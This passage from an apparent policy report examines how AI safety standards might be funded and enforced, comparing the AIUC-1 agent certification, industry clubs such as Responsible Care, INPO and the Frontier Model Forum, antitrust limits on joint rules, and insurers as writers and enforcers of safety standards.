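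It is too early to say whether certification fees cover the cost of AIUC-1. Investors put $15 million into AIUC in 2025, so the company can publish free revisions for some time even if the fees fall short. It also sells insurance to certified companies.

### AIUC's several roles

The main objection to AIUC-1 is that AIUC controls too much of the process. Cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

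AIUC checks its auditors. Schellman became its first auditor in February 2026 (Schellman 2026). Sensiba received provisional accreditation while undergoing a witness audit, in which an assessor observes the auditor at work, and announced full accreditation on November 4 (Sensiba 2026). But AIUC earns more when more companies get certificates, so it has a reason to prefer auditors who don't drive applicants away.

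AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to certify carefully, because it would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a reasonable answer for harms that the policies cover, but it does little about harms they don't cover or harms to people who never make a claim. It also doesn't give buyers an independent opinion on whether AIUC's tests are any good.

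ISO/IEC 42001 divides the work differently.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular agent | An organisation's management of AI |
| Cost of reading the text | Free | Charged per copy |
| Who issues certificates | AIUC only | Independent certifiers |
| Who accredits the auditor or certifier | AIUC | Outside accreditation bodies |
| Outside technical tests | At least every three months | Not required |

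American, Dutch and British bodies, for example, have accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. These bodies do not own the standard and do not profit when another company passes. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets rules for certifiers on impartiality, conflicts of interest and competence. ISO's general rules bar a certifier from consulting on the management systems it certifies. AIUC helps companies close gaps before its own test, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule like that.

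The outside checks make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more independent, but its holder may never have had a tester attack one of its agents. Sigman recommends the two certificates as complements. He has an interest in recommending both because his employer audits against both, but the certificates do cover different subjects.

ISO's independence also means that certifiers earn the audit fees, so ISO would need another source of income, perhaps a royalty from certifiers, if it gave the text away. AIUC can afford to give its text away because it keeps part of the business that the text creates. Taking away all of its testing and certification work would reduce its conflict of interest but also remove the money for writing the rules. Outside accreditation of AIUC and its auditors would be a milder remedy because AIUC could keep that income.

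The AICPA, the American accountants' body, may supply some outside oversight. In October 2026 it announced a joint certification with AIUC, which the two organisations describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is being piloted and is expected to launch fully in early 2027. A November podcast listed on the page of the journal's *Agentic accounting has arrived* calls the combination "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1", SOC 2 being an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data.

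Accountants who perform SOC 2 work must follow the AICPA's professional standards, which AIUC does not control. If those standards also apply to the joint certification, they would answer part of the objection about auditors, but they would not establish whether AIUC's technical tests are hard enough.

### Choosing a lenient certifier

Vendors can also look for a certifier that is likely to pass them. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a technology wants the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt it. A very strict certifier may turn the owner down, while one that approves everything won't persuade users who have doubts.

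Suppose, as a simplification, that a product's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that buyers know each certifier's pass mark. If the pass mark is 40, certified products score 70 on average.

| What buyers require on average | Lowest pass mark that satisfies them | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (trusted vendor) | 0 | 100% |
| 70 (ordinary vendor) | 40 | 60% |
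| 85 (unknown vendor) | 70 | 30% |

A trusted vendor can use a certifier that passes everybody, but an unknown vendor needs the strictest one. Lerner and Tirole reached the same general conclusion, that owners of weaker technologies turn to more credible certifiers or offer users more concessions, such as lower prices. Their later empirical work with Benjamin Chiao found that standards bodies friendlier to technology owners did ask them for fewer concessions. This is a concern for AI because the best-known developers, whose models have the most users, may feel the least pressure to choose a demanding test.

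Buyers in this model can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, which is much harder when many auditors issue reports under the same name, as with SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* reports that promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about their credibility. The AICPA had already tried to limit such promises by introducing a licence that, according to Ostendio, a software company that was the first to sign up, bars software platforms from making misleading statements about how long an audit will take or what it will cost.

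Neither account measures how much quality has fallen, so SOC 2 is evidence that auditors are tempted to lower their standards, but not of how often they do. AIUC limits the problem by running the technical tests itself, so a vendor cannot shop around for easier ones. The vendor still chooses who reviews its documents. It also has some control over what the certificate covers because, as Zeltser notes, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A company with five agents could submit only the safest one.

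### What one certificate can hide

With a single certifier, competition can't spread leniency, but Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that a monopoly certifier may profit by telling buyers very little.

Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Sellers know what their products are worth, but buyers don't. If the certifier published each product's exact value and charged $50, only sellers with products worth more than $50 would pay. The certifier would earn $25 per seller, averaged over all sellers, and no other fee would earn more.

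Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays, and buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless. Certified products are worth $50 on average, so buyers will pay $50 for one. Even the seller of the worst product will then pay a fee just under $50. Every seller buys a certificate, the certifier earns twice as much as before, and buyers learn nothing about which products are better. If some products were harmful, the certifier would gain by rejecting those, but still have no reason to distinguish among the rest. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because sellers of better products want buyers to know their products are better.

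Only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate, and its badge doesn't distinguish an agent that barely passed from one that did extremely well. But AIUC discloses more than Lizzeri's monopolist would. A certified vendor receives a report with its test results, and Fin advises buyers to ask for that report instead of relying on the badge. A bank with a security department can do that, but a person chatting with the bank's agent will probably see at most the badge.

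The report can also reveal weak evidence behind a pass. Zeltser warns that vendors can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. Two agents could therefore carry the same badge even if a tester tried to misuse one and only read the policy for the other. Publishing scores for each kind of attack would help buyers compare products, but it might also reduce fee income by driving away vendors with mediocre scores.

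### Claiming to follow the rules without a certificate

Some companies will use the free text and skip the certificate. A vendor can check its own agent against the 51 requirements and advertise that it is "aligned with AIUC-1". It isn't allowed to use the badge, and a false claim could break advertising law. But a true claim is generally lawful, and a hurried buyer may not notice the difference between alignment and certification. In the earlier example, the small vendor would lose $110,000 by getting certified. If it already met most of the requirements, it could claim alignment for almost nothing and win some of the same customers.

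Other companies have built products around the text. Mindgard offers a readiness self-assessment and advice on aligning with the standard, and Drata announced in *New Framework Support* (2026) that its compliance software now includes AIUC-1. These products make it easier to use the standard without getting certified, but they also advertise it and prepare some customers for the audit. AIUC probably gains from them as long as buyers care whether a company is certified or only claims to follow the standard.

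The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, has added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry of security assessments, so buyers can check whether a vendor is certified without relying on a logo on the vendor's website. They must still find out whether the certificate covers the agent they want to use and the model version behind it.

### Products and the models beneath them

The AIUC-1 certificates described here cover products, most of which run on other companies' models. None covers a frontier model. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but it covers the company's management system, not any particular Claude model.

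One obstacle to selling certification is access to the software. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their proprietary software is reliable and secure. Another obstacle is weak demand for tests that don't protect the buyer. A bank may insist on a certified refund agent to protect its own money, but testing the underlying model for pathogen risks would not make its refunds any safer.

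Certifying every product built on the model would not solve this either. Someone who wants dangerous help will avoid a refund agent with strong safeguards and look for a service on the same model with weaker ones. UL's mark worked because insurers and inspectors could keep an unsafe lamp out of a building. Only the developer that trained a frontier model has comparable control over all access to it, and the developer loses that control once it releases the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.

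## Sharing the cost among members of an association

Ten developers are too few to support a standard through certification fees, but they could share the cost of writing it. In the earlier example, each would gain $0.5 million from a testing standard that costs $2.4 million to write. If eight of them paid $0.3 million each, those eight would each gain a net $0.2 million, while the two that paid nothing would each gain the full $0.5 million. Every developer would therefore prefer not to pay, but if three don't, the contributions won't cover the cost.

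### Pledges with a refund

Suppose a foundation asks each developer to pledge $0.3 million and promises a full refund unless at least eight sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons for not contributing, which a refund affects differently. Some people expect to benefit without paying, while others fear wasting their money on a project that is never finished. The refund removes the fear of waste. It also makes each signer decisive when exactly eight sign, because a signer that withdrew would cancel the standard and lose its $0.2 million gain.

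| Other developers that sign | Gain from signing | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 7 | $0.2 million | $0 |
| 8 or 9 | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |

Universal refusal can still be an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. When six or fewer developers sign, one more signature achieves nothing. Of the possible combinations of signers, 848 are failures of this kind and only 45 are successes with exactly eight signers. These counts show how much the outcome depends on what each developer expects the others to do, but they are not probabilities, since developers can talk to each other. If signing costs even a small legal fee, a developer that expects the pledge to fail has a positive reason to refuse.

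Tabarrok proposes paying signers a bonus if the pledge fails. Suppose the foundation promises each signer $20,000 if fewer than eight sign. A developer that expects failure can now earn $20,000 by signing, so it is no longer stable for every developer to refuse. If no developer chooses at random, exactly eight sign in every remaining equilibrium, and the foundation pays no bonuses. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee of bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run without anyone claiming on it.

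Two developers would still get the standard without paying. If a third refused to sign, hoping to do the same, the pledge would fail and the foundation would owe seven bonuses, or $140,000. The foundation could avoid free-riding by requiring all ten to sign, at $0.24 million each. Signing would then be the better choice whatever the others did, which is why Tabarrok calls the contract "dominant". But any one developer could stop the project by refusing to sign.

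The foundation also has to guess what the standard is worth to each developer. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. When he clusters the valuations closely around the average, it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that the method will rarely raise much money because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. This is less of a problem with ten well-known companies than with a large group of strangers. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

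Pledges work best for something built once, such as a bridge. A standard that costs $912,000 a year to maintain, as in the rapid-ageing example, would need new pledges every year, so regular membership dues are more practical.

### Clubs and their reputations

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) describes voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Many people can enjoy a club good, such as a golf course, at the same time, but its owner can exclude those who don't pay. In a voluntary programme, the club good is a reputation. Everyone breathes the cleaner air that members produce, but only members can use the programme's name with customers, investors and regulators.

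If the standard will be written anyway, each of the ten developers saves $0.3 million by staying out, so it will join only if membership brings a reputation worth more than that. If members must also run the tests, which cost each member $1 million, the reputation must be worth more than $1.3 million. But a member that secretly skips the tests saves $1 million and keeps its reputation until somebody finds out.

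Potoski and Prakash therefore attach as much importance to enforcement as to the rules. They list three enforcement tools, all of which cost money: outside audits, disclosure of results, and sanctions. Strict rules also put off some companies, so a small, strict club may do less good than a large, moderate one. But if every company joins, membership doesn't help the public identify the better ones. Members also need to trust that the club won't tighten its rules once it has become hard to leave, and the public needs to trust that it won't quietly relax them.

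Some clubs seem to work. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) found that members of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits, on average polluted less and complied better with government rules. The record of clubs run by industry associations is more mixed.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who studied such environmental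 codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts.

The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could do so by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

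The best-known test of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used a federal database in which factories report their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry, and measured how the difference changed from year to year.

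Large companies, well-known companies and those that depended heavily on chemicals were more likely to be members, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme offered them a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones.

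Members then improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year compared with a standard deviation in yearly improvement of about 0.4. When King and Lenox instead followed the same companies over time, the effect was no longer significant, partly because few companies joined or left. They were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up improvement than that it had done harm.

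A second comparison covered total emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990 onwards, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest one possible reason: the programme turned outsiders' attention towards companies that had not joined. If so, it might have reduced pollution mainly among companies that had never agreed to its rules.

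Later work accounted for the fact that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join without directly affecting the owner's plant in Louisiana. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that membership raised air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

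The same two economists found much better results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. A company has its own reasons to avoid an explosion, which can kill its workers and destroy its plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people, as it would with pathogen risks from AI.

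### When outside certification became compulsory

The association did try to strengthen the programme. In 1996 it introduced reviews by other companies, but these did not check for breaches of regulations. In 1998 campaigners asked member plants for information that the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), a working paper by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors in 2002. Members had to obtain it between 2005 and 2007 and renew it every three years.

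Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions. They compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The 2014 working paper had suggested that safety may already have been in every company's interest, leaving certification little to add.

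That explanation doesn't work for pollution, where there was more room to improve. A more likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and reviewing progress but still set an easy target. These studies cannot rule out a small benefit, but they give an association of AI developers little reason to expect that auditing its members' procedures would make their models safer.

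### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. The founders believed that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the utilities' support for INPO to this shared danger. Such damage can spread to other countries, as it did when Germany decided to close its own reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

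INPO inspects far more closely than Responsible Care did. According to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO helped to write, plants receive a major visit about every two years. The fullest reviews have usually had teams of 18 to 25 experts, who watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and look at how managers respond to problems. Between visits, INPO's staff analyse each plant's data for early signs of decline, and plants that perform poorly get more attention.

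An INPO site visit produces an overall rating from 1 to 5, and the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting. Reporting to the chief executive matters because a plant manager might hide bad news or lack the money to fix the problem, while the chief executive can order repairs or replace the manager. INPO also briefs company boards when they invite it. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, chief executives sit on INPO's board and every member attends the annual conference. At the conference, chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor rating is embarrassing.

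The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this peer pressure with its power to shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, a political scientist whose book on INPO judged it highly successful, as calling the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An independent board linked to INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes. The commission observes some of the board's work and accepts its standards as meeting federal requirements.

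INPO's advantages are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Its former head, James Ellis, listed several in a presentation: the utilities mostly served separate regions, used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. So they could let one another's engineers walk around their plants. Chemical companies are more numerous and varied, and they compete for the same customers.

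Since INPO's founding, unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and safety equipment more reliable, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to INPO. The commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and equipment improved. Utilities also had strong financial reasons to run their plants well, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive. Since every utility joined, researchers could never compare members with outsiders, as they did for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft describes this as a general problem in studying concentrated industries.

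INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the commission had caught. INPO began special reviews of this kind of corrosion the following year. The evidence for INPO consists of a plausible mechanism and a good overall record, without a controlled comparison. That is still better than the evidence for Responsible Care, where a comparison found no reduction in pollution.

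It is unclear whether INPO can keep the nuclear industry united as new companies enter it. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. Their hesitation may be reasonable, because some of these companies have only designs so far and INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a committee through which INPO is asking newcomers what they need.

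If newcomers stay out after they begin operating, they will benefit from the public trust the members' record has earned while putting it at risk. Insurers already consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor, which may give newcomers a reason to join. Camacho reports that the commission's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer public inspections. Fewer inspections could save money, but they would remove some of the regulatory pressure that helps INPO work.

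### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its member companies, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members and several philanthropic donors also committed more than $10 million to a separate fund for AI safety research. If six of the ten developers in the example formed a similar association, each could pay $0.4 million towards the $2.4 million standard and have a net gain of $0.1 million. The other four would gain $0.5 million each without paying.

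The Forum publishes reports that outsiders can use for free, on topics such as testing models for dangerous abilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. The reports mostly compare methods and describe good practice, and do not set a score that a model must reach before release. A small developer can follow the advice without joining, which helps safety but gives the developer no reason to pay dues.

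Other benefits are for members only. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a new way to make chatbots reveal instructions for a weapon, the others can check their own models before the method spreads. This information is a club good with practical value, so the Forum does not have to rely on reputation alone. But secrecy can leave non-members unaware that their models have the same weakness.

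The table compares the Forum with the two older programmes.

| | Responsible Care, early 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 100 chemical companies | All US nuclear utilities | Six large AI companies in 2024 |
| Who checks members | Members themselves | Teams of visiting experts | No published system of checks |
| Who learns the result | The association | The utility's chief executive | No published ratings |
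| Penalty for poor conduct | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from peers, then the regulator | No published penalties |

The Forum is much better placed to fund rules than to enforce them. It can choose whom to admit, and it expects members to show a commitment to safety. But nothing it has published gives it the power to inspect a member's models, fine a member or stop a release. Each company sets its own safety policy.

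AI developers share the nuclear industry's main reason for cooperating. If one company's model helped someone cause a disaster, governments might restrict every developer. An association would also have so few members that each would notice if another stopped contributing. But the AI industry doesn't meet Ellis's other conditions. Developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they have good reason to keep a rival's engineers away from an unreleased model. Independent staff could do the inspections under strict confidentiality and report a rating to each company's chief executive, but members would still have to accept criticism from a body they fund.

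None of the six companies is Chinese, so even perfect compliance would leave out several important developers. As with the AIUC-1 badge, customers can learn little from membership about how companies' safety practices differ.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law limits how far competitors can discipline each other, and King and Lenox name it as one reason the chemical association was so lenient with its members. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, but usually judge others by weighing their effects on competition, which is called the rule of reason.

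Developers that write a test together, publish it and decide separately whether to use it run a fairly low legal risk. The risk rises if they agree to punish a company that refuses to use the test. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the maker of a gas heater complained that the American Gas Association had unfairly denied it a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association would not supply gas to heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a member. Expulsion carries much more legal risk if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need.

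The Forum could probably exclude Cedar, the developer that skipped the pathogen test in the earlier example, from its workshops, provided it applied fair criteria. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out a large share of the world's computing power. If they agreed through the Forum not to rent any to Cedar until its model passed the test, Cedar could argue that they had cut off something it needed to compete. Each company may generally set its own safety conditions for customers, as long as it decides alone.

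An agreement to hold back the members' own products raises a different problem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers that jointly paused their work because the race between them was dangerous would face the same objection. A narrower agreement to release only models that pass a safety test would be easier to defend, especially if the test was objective and open to everyone, but the outcome would still be uncertain.

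The way an association writes its rules can also have legal consequences. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected political lobbying, even though many governments adopt the association's code as law. The decision gives newcomers some protection from firms that act together, but it also means that a real safety rule can lead to a lawsuit if it happens to favour the companies that voted for it.

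Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for some standards bodies. Under a 2004 law, courts must apply the rule of reason to their standard-setting, and a body that notifies the government in advance can limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the body must have open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal, so a closed group of leading developers might not qualify. The law also does not protect the companies that take part.

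In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Developers can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement. A favourable answer lowers the risk of a government case but does not stop a rival or a customer from suing.

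INPO largely avoided this problem because the utilities could pass their findings about a badly run plant to a public regulator with the legal power to close it, so they never had to organise a boycott. The Forum could also give a regulator its evidence about Cedar, but this would change Cedar's plans only if the regulator had the power to delay the release.

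## Insurers as writers and enforcers of standards

An association of AI developers can pay for a safety test but has little power over a member that ignores it. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that skips the test, or charge that company more. The insurer also has a financial stake in the result, because it pays if the company causes a loss.

Copying hurts an insurer less than it hurts a standards body that sells its documents. The standards body may lose a sale when somebody copies a document. An insurer that pays to develop a fire-safety rule saves money whenever the rule prevents a fire in a building it insures, even if every rival uses the same rule.

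### From a standard to a claim

Suppose the vendor of the pharmacy chatbot wants $10 million of cover against claims from patients who receive dangerous advice. The insurer first sets a standard, which might require the vendor to run every new version through the 500-question test. It then sends an inspector or hires a testing firm to check whether the vendor does this.

The result helps the insurer decide whether to offer cover and how much to charge. The insurer may make the vendor pay the first $100,000 of any loss, so that the vendor still has a reason to be careful. It may also add an exclusion, a clause that removes certain losses from the policy, such as those from advice about children's doses. If the chatbot harms a patient, the insurer investigates the claim and may refuse to pay if the vendor skipped the test. Refusal punishes the vendor but can leave the patient without compensation.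 The insurer learns from each claim which safeguards failed and can revise the standard.

Insurers need these tools partly because of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for their losses. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers more than offset this effect, leaving their customers safer than they would be without insurance. Trout now works at AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, but AIUC did not fund the research.

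### What an insurer gains from a safer customer

Suppose the vendor has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year in claims and charges $250,000, which also covers its running costs and profit. A $50,000 control, such as software that holds back risky answers until a pharmacist has checked them, would cut that chance to 1 per cent. Expected claims would fall by $100,000 a year, so the insurer would be $50,000 better off after one year even if it bought the control itself.

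At renewal, however, a rival can offer the safer vendor the same cover for $150,000. The rival earns its usual $50,000 margin without paying for the control, and the first insurer must match the price or lose the customer. The first insurer's total gain depends on how long it keeps the savings.

| Time the insurer keeps the savings | Gain after paying for the control |
|---|---|
| Three years | $250,000 |
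| One year | $50,000 |
| Six months | $0 |
| Three months | $25,000 loss |

The insurer could avoid this risk by offering the vendor a lower premium for buying the control. But somebody has to pay for the research that identified the control. If the research cost $2.4 million, an insurer that gained $50,000 from each customer would need 48 customers to recover it. If it kept the savings for three years, ten would be enough.

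An insurer may prefer its customers to stay risky. If it always charges 25 per cent more than expected claims, its margin on the vendor falls from $50,000 to $25,000 once the vendor adopts the control. Avraham and Porat warn in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers might act to preserve long-term risks for similar reasons. Trout answers that lower premiums attract more customers, and that a legal duty to carry insurance stops the safest customers from dropping it.

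A vendor that could pay the whole $10 million would buy the control even without an insurer, since it saves $100,000 a year for $50,000. But a vendor with only $3 million can't lose more than that, so the control is worth just $30,000 a year to it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. An insurer liable for the full $10 million would still want the control, so insurance adds the most where a company could do more damage than it can pay for.

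### Factory fires

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had installed fire doors and other safeguards. According to Hagley, an American museum of business history, the insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners started their own company. It was a mutual, meaning its customers owned it. FM's *Our history* says it covered only "good risk" factories and returned leftover premiums to them. Because members already received part of the savings from making their mills safer, they had less reason to switch insurers afterwards.

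Edward Atkinson became president of a similar mutual in Boston in 1878. He recalled asking the head of an ordinary insurance company whether it covered cotton mills. The man replied, "we will insure them to burn up at a very low rate". A great fire in Boston later ruined that company.

Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, describes how he began by dropping dangerous mills and listing the causes of past fires. Broken lanterns came up so often that his company examined those the mills were using and found none safe. It spent five years working with a manufacturer on a safe, affordable lantern. After that, Atkinson knew of no large loss at an insured mill that anyone could reasonably blame on a faulty lantern.

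Atkinson also made automatic sprinklers a condition of cover, against the wishes of some colleagues. The mills took twenty years to finish installing them. In one case, his company renewed a policy on condition that the owner extend the sprinklers, and greatly reduced its own share of the cover until the work was done. The mill burned down six weeks before the sprinkler work would have been finished. It was the largest loss the mutuals had ever suffered, but Atkinson's company paid much less than its usual share.

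The mutuals split the cost of inspections and gave away much of what they learned. They recommended powerful roof hydrants for a New York warehouse they did not insure, and an insurance agent in Philadelphia copied the idea. Both systems later helped stop large fires. In 1886 the mutuals opened a laboratory to test sprinklers and other devices (*Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*).

No member of these companies had to pay anything beyond the normal premium in the fifty years to 1900. Part of that success came from refusing to insure bad mills, and Atkinson was describing his own work. The lantern story is stronger evidence because it follows one cause of fire before and after the change. Atkinson thought the system unsafe for crowded city districts, where even a careful owner cannot control a neighbour's carelessness.

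### Nuclear plants

American insurers were unwilling to cover the first commercial nuclear plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and promised government help with the largest losses, and insurers then formed a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that pooling removes the problem of rivals copying an insurer's safety advice. The pool has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so no competitor can win a plant's business after the pool has helped to make the plant safer.

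The pool's engineers inspect plants and can add a surcharge to the premium. Their ratings have tended to agree with the regulator's reports and with a safety index from INPO, the operators' institute. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join INPO, so a utility that left INPO would risk losing its cover.

Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years, and a later review of real incidents supported the insurers' estimate. However, insurers charge extra when they are unsure, so the high premiums may partly reflect caution rather than better knowledge. The pool has also never risked the full cost of a meltdown, because its policies have a limit that has hardly risen since 1957 after inflation.

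### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. It hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and offer discounts for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this never happened. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, which miss a lot. For example, a company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts.

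Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. The chatbot vendor would then pay $250,000 with or without the control. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same two scholars, adds that insurers avoided more accurate checks because they feared annoyed customers would go to a competitor. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case the record helped someone sue. Omitting that record reduces a company's liability but not its chance of being attacked again.

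Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders. Tech Policy Press also partly credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, despite two huge attacks, claims came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums. A surge in ransomware claims around 2020 did surprise insurers, which he attributes to the pandemic.

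Both accounts can be right. An insurer with thousands of customers can set profitable premiums on average without knowing which customers are careful, as Trout accepts. The spread of multi-factor authentication suggests that insurers can promote a simple, easily checked measure. It is much less certain that they can judge something as complicated as an AI model. The debate also relies largely on evidence of how insurers behave, not on comparisons of attacks on similar companies with and without insurance.

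The size of the possible loss may also matter. Trout's review of pollution insurance found that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seemed to make it worse, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce them.

### AI cover and exclusions in 2026

Insurance Journal reported that AIUC said at its launch in July 2025 that safer AI agents would get better insurance terms. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) says a policy might cover, for example, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data or a financial assistant that misquotes tax rules.

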